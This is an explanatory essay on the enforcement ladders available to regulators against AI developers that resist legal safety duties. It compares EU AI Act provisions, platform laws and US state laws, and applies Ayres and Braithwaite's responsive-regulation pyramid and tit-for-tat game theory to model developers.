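# How regulators can escalate against AI developers that resist safety duties

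## The duties, the sanctions and the gap between a fine and a ban

Several governments now place legal safety duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence. In the European Union, some of these duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that develops a model able to do many different tasks and puts it on the market. Regulators can ask the company for documents, warn it, fine it and, in some places, order its product off the market. Enforcement is harder when a developer refuses a duty and treats the fine as a cost of business, or does not pay it. The next step may then be market exclusion, which is an order to block, withdraw or recall a service or model in a jurisdiction. Exclusion hurts the businesses and people who rely on the product as well as the company, and the company knows that this gives the regulator a reason to hesitate.

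An enforcement ladder is an ordered set of responses to non-compliance, from advice to the heaviest sanction, with rules for moving up and down. The best-known version is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which persuasion settles most cases at the base and few reach the peak. A schedule of penalties is a ladder only if it also has a trigger (the fact that allows or obliges the regulator to act), a step (what the regulator then does), a deadline after which the regulator may go further, and a route back down, so that a company that complies can end the matter.

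The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains one procedure with all of these parts, in Article 79. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article along with the rest of the Act as it has stood since July 2026. Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. It applies when a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system, and if it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fixes the fault in time, the procedure goes no further. Otherwise, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states.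 They have three months to object, or 30 days where the Act prohibits the practice outright. The measure stands unless one of them objects, in which case the Commission decides whether it is justified. The member state must lift any measure that the Commission finds unjustified.

On paper, the national authority must escalate, but the Commission has wide discretion in dealing with a model's developer.

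### What the Commission can do to the provider of a model

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

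Enforcement tends to start with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must include its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, even if the company has met its other duties.

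If the documents do not settle the question, the AI Office may test the model itself under Article 92. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, allows access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would let it watch the evaluators at work.

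Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of corrective measures from a provider. It may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 obliges providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it). It may request measures to reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, this last request is the most severe but needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", while a request to reduce a risk needs an evaluation behind it. General principles of EU law, above all proportionality, would presumably lead a court to require more.

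Under Article 93, the Commission can *request* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its AI model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whose wording in September 2026 suggests a stronger power: he said the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". If the provider declines the request, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the original breach, to a refusal to hand over documents and to a refusal to let the evaluators in.

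Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's July procedural regulation, the Commission may order interim measures against a model provider before it opens formal proceedings. These are temporary orders to prevent serious harm before an investigation is finished, and they may include keeping the model off the market. The case must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find that the provider appears, on first view, to have infringed the Act.

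It is not yet clear how firm this power is. The AI Act's articles on models do not provide for interim measures. The Commission created the power under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider subject to an interim order would have an obvious argument that barring a model from the market is more than a detailed arrangement. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to rely on the article's general ground and treat the disobedience as an infringement of the Act's "relevant provisions".

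Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, though a pending court case can extend that limit.

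The Act gives the Commission a limited way to de-escalate. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make them binding and declare the matter closed. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied false information, or if the risks change significantly. For model providers, these articles fix very little about the order or timing of enforcement steps. The Commission largely decides both, and it may request a recall without first imposing a fine.

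### The July 2026 amendment and the reach of daily payments

The usual way to put pressure on a company that has already absorbed a fine is the periodic penalty payment, a sum that accrues for each day a breach continues. It is the plainest example of an intermediate sanction: heavier than a one-off fine, lighter than full exclusion from the market. The EU added such payments to the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and under it the AI Office can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). (The clause itself is clumsy. It puts "average daily income" next to "worldwide annual turnover", and a reader has to carry "average daily" across.)

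For most breaches, the highest one-off fine for a company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million is 3% of that turnover. Below that threshold, the fixed sum of €15 million is higher. The highest daily payment is 5% of annual turnover divided by 365. For any company above the threshold, payments at the maximum rate would therefore match the maximum fine after 219 days of defiance, or about seven months, and reach 5% of annual turnover after a full year. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million and the payments about €2.7 million a day. The amendment does not cap the total of these daily payments.

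Whether these payments help against a developer that resists its duties depends on who can be made to pay them. Article 75c(5) allows them against the operators that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1), which lists AI systems but not general-purpose models as such. The list includes systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that made the model, with exceptions for some regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and border control, financial institutions and the courts. It also includes AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

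A bold regulator might argue, however, that if a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model, the daily payments can also be imposed for breaches of its duties as a model provider. The Act's definition of "operator" includes a provider, and its definition of "provider" includes the developer of a general-purpose model. Such a developer is therefore an operator within Article 75(1), and Article 75c covers any failure to comply with "the relevant provisions". Two other passages seem to support this reading. Article 101 gives the factors for fixing "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the procedural rules for model providers mention periodic payments in their time limits.

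The narrower reading, that the daily payments do not apply to the provider of a model as such, fits the text better. Article 75(1) confers competence over obligations "in relation to" the listed systems, and a separate section of the Act, Articles 88 to 94, deals with the providers of models. The recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), treat the Commission's competence over models as already settled by Article 88 and present the new provisions as refining its competence over systems. Draft procedural rules for the new powers, which Rijo described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), also take their scope from Article 75(1). Neither of the passing mentions of periodic payments comes with a power to impose one.

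The result is a little perverse, because the AI Office can have fewer ways to enforce a more serious duty. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot built on its own model and fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine. That breaches a duty attached to the system, so the AI Office can order a correction, fine the company and charge it for every day of delay. If the same developer refuses to assess whether the model could help someone carry out a large cyberattack, it breaches a duty attached to the model, and the AI Office cannot impose the daily charge.

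For the listed systems, the AI Office has almost the full range of enforcement powers. It can ask for information by "simple request", which the company need not answer but must not answer misleadingly, or by formal decision, which the company must answer. It can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and order the company to keep documents. It can also accept commitments from the company and make them binding. It must share its preliminary findings before it declares a breach, and it must allow a reasonable period for any correction it orders. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, 7% for prohibited practices and 1% for false information. The AI Office can back nearly all of these steps with daily penalty payments. Its strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall the system, after notifying the national authority whose market this would affect.

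### Laws written for online platforms

Most of the experience with escalating sanctions comes from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms and search engines handle illegal content and wider risks to society, already gave the Commission most of the tools in the AI Act's new articles. EMR's *DSA Inhaltsverzeichnis EN* (2022), a list of the law's articles, shows them in order: requests for information (Article 67), interim measures (Article 70), commitments (Article 71), fines (Article 74), enhanced supervision of remedies (Article 75) and periodic penalty payments (Article 76). According to exl.pages.dev's *Digital Services Act*, fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover and daily payments 5% of average daily turnover. At the maximum rates, the payments take 438 days to add up to the fine. Article 82 allows a temporary block on access, but only through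 a national court and only for persistent infringements that cause serious harm and amount to crimes threatening people's lives or safety.

The DSA affects an AI developer when the developer's own service is a very large platform or search engine, or when its system is embedded in one. In the second case, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the platform's risk assessment and audit under the DSA are the starting point for assessing the AI system.

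Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out the most explicit sequence for escalation. Ofcom, the communications regulator, first issues a provisional notice that gives its reasons and may list the steps the company should take and the penalty Ofcom is considering. If Ofcom still finds a breach after the company has had a chance to reply, it issues a confirmation decision, which may require specific steps, each with a reasonable deadline, and may impose a penalty. In the decision, Ofcom must also warn the company of the further action Ofcom could take. Ofcom can enforce the required steps through a court injunction, and ignoring a step that concerns child sexual abuse material can be a criminal offence.

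The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. The percentage is more than three times the AI Act's 3%, but it applies to a narrower base. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* explains that Ofcom counts global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services. The EU percentages apply to a company's total turnover, so a conglomerate with one regulated service among many businesses could owe less under the British formula. Ofcom can also set a penalty at a daily rate, but under *Online Safety Act 2023*, Schedule 13, the daily penalty and the single penalty in one decision share a single maximum. Daily penalties therefore stop accruing once the total reaches that maximum, whereas in the EU they would continue.

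Business disruption measures are the step above a penalty. They are court orders aimed at other firms that the company relies on. A service restriction order places requirements on businesses that provide "ancillary" services to the offender. Open Rights Group's *Access denied*, a campaigning analysis of the bill before Parliament passed it, listed payment gateways, advertising networks, search engines and hosting companies among the possible targets. If a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm, Ofcom can apply for an access restriction order, which can require internet providers to block the service. Ofcom can also apply for a block straight away if the lesser order would probably not be enough, and a judge decides whether to grant it. The Act covers regulated services, mainly search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it applies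 to a model developer only to the extent that the developer runs one.

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner can issue a notice ordering a service to remove material and can ask the Federal Court for civil penalties if it refuses. A 2024 amendment set the maximum penalty for a company at 150,000 penalty units, worth A$49.5 million at that year's rate. If a company misses a deadline to act, each further day can count as a separate breach. For the worst categories of material, the Commissioner can also tell search engines to delete links and app stores to remove apps. The court can order a company to stop providing a service in Australia if it has broken the Act's online content rules at least twice in twelve months and the service has become a significant risk to community safety. These provisions, too, apply to services and the content on them, and they include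 no equivalent of the EU's duty to assess what a model is capable of.

### American laws written for AI developers

The United States shows the opposite pattern. Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at developers of the most advanced models, with mainly monetary sanctions. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also relies mainly on monetary penalties. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes, so penalties of this size are very unlikely to change its behaviour. The laws may still work through publicity, or because companies would rather not lie to an attorney general.

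| Regime | Whom it binds | Highest fine | Between the fine and exclusion | Market exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | A further fine for refusing a requested measure | Recall on request; interim order in urgent cases |
| EU AI Act, Articles 75–75d | Providers of systems built on their own models or part of the largest platforms | 3% or €15 million; 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices | Daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover | Restriction, withdrawal or recall by the AI Office |
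| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | 6% of worldwide turnover | Daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover | Temporary court-ordered block in narrow cases |
| UK Online Safety Act | Regulated online services | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million | Injunctions; court orders against payment firms and advertisers | Court-ordered block |
| Australia's Online Safety Act | Online services | 150,000 penalty units (A$49.5 million in 2024) | Removal of links and apps; new breaches for each day of delay | Court order to cease the service |
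| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Large AI developers | $1 million per violation (California); $1 million, then $3 million (New York) | Little | Sanctions mainly monetary |

### Where exclusion really is the only heavy sanction

Regulators are often said to face a jump from fine to ban, which is nearly true of the EU's duties on model providers. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but after that it cannot impose daily penalty payments or cut the company off from its payment firms or hosting providers. The severe measures left are a recall request or an interim order.

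Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer more than once, because it treats the breach, the refusal of documents, the refusal of access and the refusal of a requested measure as separate grounds. It has no equivalent of the British rule that puts penalties under one ceiling. The Commission could fine a developer for the breach, request a specific correction, and fine it again for refusing. This is a sort of intermediate sanction, but a slow one, because each round needs new preliminary findings, another reply and probably another court case. The Commission also has to keep the total proportionate.

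A recall request, one of the most severe measures available, depends on the provider's cooperation, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. If fines have already failed to change the company's behaviour, a recall request adds little except publicity and a larger fine. The interim order looks stronger, but its legal basis is new and it covers only urgent cases. Regulators therefore have few options between fining a model provider and banning its model, and the ban itself depends partly on fines.

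The description is wrong for the developer's own chatbot, since daily payments are available and the AI Office can withdraw the product by decision. A determined regulator might try to use these powers to put pressure on the developer over its model. It would still have to find a breach of a duty that applies to the system, because a dispute about the model's risk assessment does not establish such a breach, even when one company makes both the model and the chatbot.

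The platform laws fit the description least, because they provide steps between a fine and a ban. The DSA allows daily payments before a block, and a British court can restrict a service's income before it restricts users' access. The American state laws don't fit either, but for the opposite reason. A regulator there doesn't have to decide whether to use a recall power against a defiant developer, because its main option is to seek another million dollars in penalties.

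### How a developer differs from a platform

Most evidence on escalation comes from disputes with platforms, and it needs adjustment before it can be applied to model developers. A social network is roughly a single service that the company runs on servers it controls and under a well-known name, so a regulator that blocks the site and the app largely blocks the service, except for people who disguise their location.

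A model is closer to a component. The same model may reach users through the developer's own chatbot, a programming interface that other companies pay to use, a cloud company that resells access, and products whose users don't know which model they are using. An order to block the developer's website would leave most of these channels open. An order against the model itself would close them all, including those of companies that have broken no rule. A hospital's note-taking software and a bank's fraud checker could both stop working because their common supplier refused to file a risk assessment. The more successful the developer, the more customers are in that position, and the harder a recall becomes politically.

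Supervision is divided in the same way. If a developer builds a product on its own model, the AI Office supervises the product. If another company builds a similar product on the same model, a national authority generally supervises it, unless the product is part of a very large platform. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it has to ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant. The Act also gives "downstream providers", the companies that build on someone else's model, a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. They have a strong interest in complaining about missing documentation but very little in having the Commission recall the model, because their own products run on it.

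Platforms and model developers are also vulnerable to different orders. Many platforms earn their money from advertising, so an order that drives away advertisers directly reduces their revenue. For a model developer that relies on subscriptions and business contracts, an order against its payment processor or computing supplier would do far more damage. A British-style service restriction order might therefore hurt a developer more than a platform, provided that the law covered the developer and the supplier had enough business in the country to have a reason to obey the court.

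Recalling or withdrawing a model is harder once its developer has published the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy and modify it without the developer's help. The AI Act defines "recall" as a measure to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, and "withdrawal" as a measure to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions cover only AI systems, although Article 93 applies the terms to models. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, they presumably mean that the developer turns off access from the EU. If the weights have been published, the developer can take down its own download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but this doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

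The European Parliament and Council recognised this at least once, in the recitals on a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. There they distinguish providers "retaining effective control over AI systems, for instance through a platform", from those that make open-source releases, and ask only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. Articles 91 to 93 do not make this distinction. After release, a sanction can still cost the developer money and influence what it publishes next, but it cannot undo the publication. A regulator worried about a particular set of weights would have to act before their release. Article 2(8) limits the use of the interim order at that stage, because it exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. The order requires an apparent infringement,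 which may be difficult to show for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

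## The case for starting with persuasion and escalating by steps

The enforcement pyramid is part of a wider theory called responsive regulation. The criminologist John Braithwaite developed it from fieldwork in coal mines, pharmaceutical companies and nursing homes, and the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres contributed more of the game theory. They advise regulators to ask first, get tougher by steps if the company refuses, and ease off once it complies.

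When Braithwaite wrote *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990), most academics who studied regulation thought that companies obey the law only under threat, while most regulators thought that companies could usually be persuaded to. Braithwaite argued that both sides were partly right, because executives want both to make money and to be law-abiding, and which motive prevails varies with the occasion. Companies will therefore exploit a regulator that only ever persuades, while a regulator that mostly punishes will alienate people who meant to comply.

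### Why persuasion comes first

The plainest reason to start with persuasion is that it takes less money and time than suing. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes too readily has less time to inspect mines.

Persuasion also preserves goodwill. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes for-profit nursing homes that agreed to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Treating such people as cheats insults them, and they may stop policing themselves. If enough companies feel insulted, an industry develops what Braithwaite calls a subculture of resistance, in which firms teach each other how to fight the regulator and look for loopholes. The state then writes narrower rules to close the loopholes, and inspectors check small,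 visible faults while missing the large ones.

A friendly inspector also learns more. In the American and Australian nursing homes that Braithwaite's team observed, staff gave inspectors a useful tip-off at nearly every inspection. Some coal mine safety directors took the inspector aside and asked for an order to fix a hazard, because head office would pay for the repair only if the regulator insisted.

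Two of these arguments carry over well to AI developers. Braithwaite thought that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than detailed rules can, as it does in AI. A developer also knows far more about its model than any regulator does, so the regulator needs the developer's employees to be willing to talk. The argument from goodwill is less certain to carry over. A nursing home manager sees the residents every day, but a developer doesn't know the people a dangerous model might harm, and the harm may never happen.

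Persuasion will not work on everyone. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply too, but only if the threat of punishing the 5% was credible. Those figures are one official's impression, but later research found a similar pattern. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that many broke the law occasionally, some did so chronically and others never did.

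### The game behind tit-for-tat

Ayres and Braithwaite adopted a strategy called tit-for-tat to deal with the firms that cheat. The regulator cooperates with a company until the company cheats, then punishes it, and resumes cooperating as soon as the company does. The political scientist John Scholz had applied this strategy to regulation in 1984, borrowing from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which describes computer tournaments between strategies.

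Scholz treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The payoffs to an AI developer below use the usual textbook numbers. Nobody has measured them for a real developer.

| Letter | What happens in one round | Payoff to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | The developer cheats while the regulator trusts it | 5 |
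| R (reward) | The developer complies and the regulator cooperates | 3 |
| P (punishment) | The developer cheats and the regulator punishes it | 1 |
| S (the "sucker's payoff") | The developer complies and the regulator punishes it anyway | 0 |

In a single round, the developer gets a higher payoff by cheating whatever the regulator does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). In a repeated game, the result depends on how much the developer cares about later rounds. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. If *w* is 0.5, a payoff is worth half as much to the developer if it comes in the next round, and a quarter as much if it comes in the round after that. The weight reflects both the developer's impatience and the chance that there will be a next round.

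Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat. A developer that always complies earns 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). One that always cheats earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Always complying is at least as good as always cheating if *w* is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half here.

A cleverer developer cheats in every other round, complying while the regulator punishes it and cheating again once the regulator has forgiven it. Its payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, totalling 5/(1 − *w*²). Always complying does at least as well only if *w* is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3. Tit-for-tat has to deter both kinds of cheating, so the threshold is the higher of the two figures. Axelrod showed that if *w* is above this threshold, the developer cannot gain from any other pattern of cheating either.

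A developer racing for a short-term lead may well give the next round a weight below two thirds. Suppose a round lasts a year and the developer sees a 30% chance each year that the race will end, either because someone wins or because the money runs out. If it also values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, the weight is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, and cheating every other year pays slightly better than complying. The race can also increase the temptation to cheat. If skipping a risk assessment brings a launch forward and raises T from 5 to 5.5, the threshold rises to five sixths. If T reaches 6, tit-for-tat fails against any developer that prefers money now to money later.

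The regulator can respond with heavier sanctions. If they cut P to −1 and S to −3, the threshold falls to one third. It can also respond faster. If a developer's impatience is spread evenly over the year, a weight of 0.4 on next year implies a weight of about 0.8 on the next quarter. The regulator could therefore keep this developer compliant by answering each breach within three months, but not by taking a year.

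The calculation assumes that the regulator notices every breach. A developer that skips a safety test may go undetected for months, which has the same effect as a slow response. Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that persuasion fails when a profit-seeking company expects to deal with the regulator only once, like a traveller who cheats customs in a foreign country. A developer that believes its next model will decide who wins the AI race is in nearly the same position, even if it is based in the regulator's own country.

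### Why a regulator with a heavy sanction can speak softly

Ayres and Braithwaite's best-known claim is that the tougher the sanction at the peak of the pyramid, the more disputes regulators can resolve through conversation at the base. They call a regulator that has such a sanction but mostly relies on conversation a "benign big gun".

The idea came from a study in which Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke a station's licence, but a lawyer for the Australian Consumers' Association called its approach "regulation by raised eyebrows". The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at huge cost. These agencies rarely prosecuted anyone either.

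This evidence is suggestive at best. Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether the quiet agencies achieved more than the others. An agency may leave a power unused because the industry behaves well, or because the agency fears the industry or is too friendly with it. Differences in licensing also weaken the comparison with AI. A bank or broadcaster needs a licence to operate and deals with the licensing body for as long as it is in business. The EU does not license general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to take away market access that the developer already has.

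### Why many steps work better than one large one

A heavy sanction is not enough by itself. Braithwaite's example is a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. That sanction is too drastic for all but extraordinary offences, and the stations know this, so a demand to "cooperate or else" carries little weight. Similarly, when a crime carries the death penalty and jurors think that excessive, they acquit.

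A regulator needs responses that match the seriousness of each offence. *Responsive Regulation* illustrates this with five offences of rising seriousness, A to E, and a law that provides only two punishments, both of which the public considers right for C and D. The regulator cannot punish A or B, because either punishment would look excessive. It can punish E, but too lightly, and a company bold enough to go that far may find that the offence is worth committing. For an AI developer, A might be submitting documents late, and E might be releasing a model after its own tests showed serious danger.

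Their sample pyramid has six steps: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. They care more about the shape than the particular sanctions, which should vary by industry. A second pyramid covers a whole industry, which starts with self-regulation and faces stricter kinds of regulation if that fails. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. A law that required AI developers to write safety plans, and then held them to the approved text, would fit at this level.

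Escalating by steps also helps deter stalling. The political scientists Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a company can benefit from resisting even a rule that is cheap to follow, because negotiating postpones the cost and may win concessions. Under a pyramid, stalling becomes more expensive the longer it lasts, because penalties rise and inspections become more frequent.

### Why forgiveness must follow compliance

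In the game, a forgiving regulator makes it possible for the developer to cheat every other round. Punishing forever after a single breach would prevent this and lower the threshold from two thirds to one half. Ayres and Braithwaite still want the regulator to forgive, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to reform, and a state that keeps punishing people who now obey the law loses legitimacy with everyone else. Forgiveness also encourages managers to think of themselves as law-abiding, which Braithwaite considers more important than its effect on their calculations.

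They add the political theorist Robert Goodin's precaution to forgive but never forget. After escalating once, a regulator can start the next dispute politely while still remembering how the company behaved in the last one.

A company may even help carry out its own punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite take this idea from the economics of cartels, where a short, painful penalty followed by a return to normal relations can keep members following the cartel's rules, as long as anyone who resists the penalty gets a worse one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers, who published reports on the companies' misconduct. An AI regulator could ask a developer to pay for an outside evaluation of its model and publish the results, then close the case once the developer has fixed the faults.

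### What outside groups add

A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years, and tries to stay on good terms with them, may end up serving their interests. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which gives citizens' groups a legal role in the regulatory process alongside the regulator and the company. For example, a trade union might monitor safety at a plant. Braithwaite writes on his website that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

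The risk of capture is probably higher with AI than with nursing homes, because there are few leading developers and the regulator depends on them for technical knowledge. The AI Act gives downstream companies and the scientific panel a role, but neither is the kind of independent citizens' group that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, since the companies depend on the developers' models and the panel advises the regulator.

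*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that interest groups influence regulation in subtler and more varied ways than Ayres and Braithwaite allow, so giving some of them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collect more practical worries. People may dispute whom a group represents, the group may turn into a shadow regulator, and three-way bargaining may end in gridlock. These are serious problems for AI, where public interest groups disagree about which risks matter. A regulator could reduce these problems by giving several groups access to information and a right to be heard, while keeping the decision for itself.

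### What the empirical tests show

The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pools 80 effect sizes from 58 earlier studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. It sorts them into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of several treatments. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study and the measure of effect. The combinations had a consistent, significant effect on both companies and individuals.

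Braithwaite cites the review as evidence that responsive regulation works. The review does count against relying on punishment alone, but it did not test a pyramid. A regulator that inspects, educates and fines all at once uses several treatments without escalating from one to the next, so the result does not show whether persuasion should come first, how high the peak should be or whether forgiveness helps. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite's (2016) response published alongside the review, called its conclusions credible within the considerable limits of the data. He accepted that researchers still had to work out which mixture to use and how to combine punishment with persuasion.

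The underlying studies are also weak. An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public policy, gives the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues a confidence rating of "Low". An earlier version from 2014, by largely the same team, found no significant effect on companies from laws (5 studies), regulatory policies (18) or punitive sanctions (10). On that basis, *Corporate crime deterrence*, a page in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database, rates such strategies "Ineffective". All 33 results came from cross-sectional studies, which compare companies at one point in time. With such studies, it is hard to separate the effect of sanctions on offending from regulators' tendency to sanction the worst offenders.

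A more direct test comes from Australia, where the securities regulator adopted a responsive strategy to enforce the rule that listed companies must promptly disclose news that could move their share price. Choi, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied the strategy's effect on compliance in *Responsive Enforcement Strategy and Corporate Compliance with Disclosure Regulations*, as did Choi (2022) in a thesis. Outsiders can't directly observe what a company has kept quiet, so Choi inferred compliance from the market. If companies disclose more, analysts' forecasts should become more accurate and agree more closely, and shares should become easier to trade.

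After the regulator fully adopted the strategy, forecast errors fell and analysts' forecasts differed less from one another. Choi also compared trading in Australia with trading in New Zealand, to allow for changes in technology and the economy that affected both. As the regulator introduced the strategy, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed significantly and turnover rose.

This is better evidence for the strategy as a whole than the meta-analysis, because it follows one regulator through a change of approach. But it cannot show which part of the strategy was effective, and some other change in Australia at the time could have had the same effect. Disclosure duties are also easier to enforce than AI safety duties, because share prices reveal within minutes that a company was withholding news, and regulators have no such market signal when a developer's risk assessment is careless.

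A follow-up study by Chen, Choi and colleagues (2023), *The effectiveness of sanctions on disclosure regulation*, offers some support for the middle of the pyramid. They found that after the Australian regulator imposed a civil or administrative sanction on one company, trading conditions improved for others in the same industry, compared with companies elsewhere. They concluded that lighter, cheaper sanctions are useful. AI developers might respond similarly when a rival is sanctioned, as there are few of them and they watch each other closely.

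In *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, Gunningham (2015) finds "qualified evidence" for responsive regulation in the wider research, and adds that tit-for-tat changes behaviour more than attitudes. He thinks the approach works best where a regulator deals often with large, easily identified firms. Leading AI developers fit that description better than firms in most industries.

### Objections and replies

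Baldwin and Black, two legal scholars at the London School of Economics, object that companies break rules for different reasons. If most offenders in an industry won't listen, starting with advice wastes time, and Gunningham warns that persuasion can be disastrous with such firms. Baldwin and Black argue that the regulator should study its targets and start higher up the pyramid where the evidence justifies it. They add that the regulator may have to go straight to the top where a breach could be catastrophic.

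Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators misjudge people. They met managers who seemed ruthless in one dispute and responsible in the next, and thought that treating a company as incorrigible could make it so. Braithwaite later came to agree partly with his critics. He would still have regulators start with negotiation, but then treat companies according to their motives: talk with the willing, deter the calculating, and remove from the market those too incompetent or irrational to respond to either approach.

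Baldwin and Black seem to have the stronger argument when it comes to AI developers. They recommend targeting where companies are easy to analyse, and a regulator with only a handful of leading developers to oversee can get to know each one well. Starting with persuasion makes sense when a developer has no record, but if it has already defied an order, the regulator has good reason to start the next dispute with a tougher measure.

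Limited resources are another difficulty. In 2005, Baldwin and Black held 50 interview sessions with staff at Britain's environment department, covering seven areas of enforcement. In fisheries, inspectors could check only a tiny share of boats and landings, and the government's auditors thought it impossible to determine how many offences went undetected. A tit-for-tat strategy has little effect on skippers who never meet an inspector. An AI regulator has far fewer companies to watch, but each one takes more expertise to inspect, and every formal step involves lawyers. Baldwin and Black add that some agencies will not take even a small step unless they have enough evidence for the largest one.

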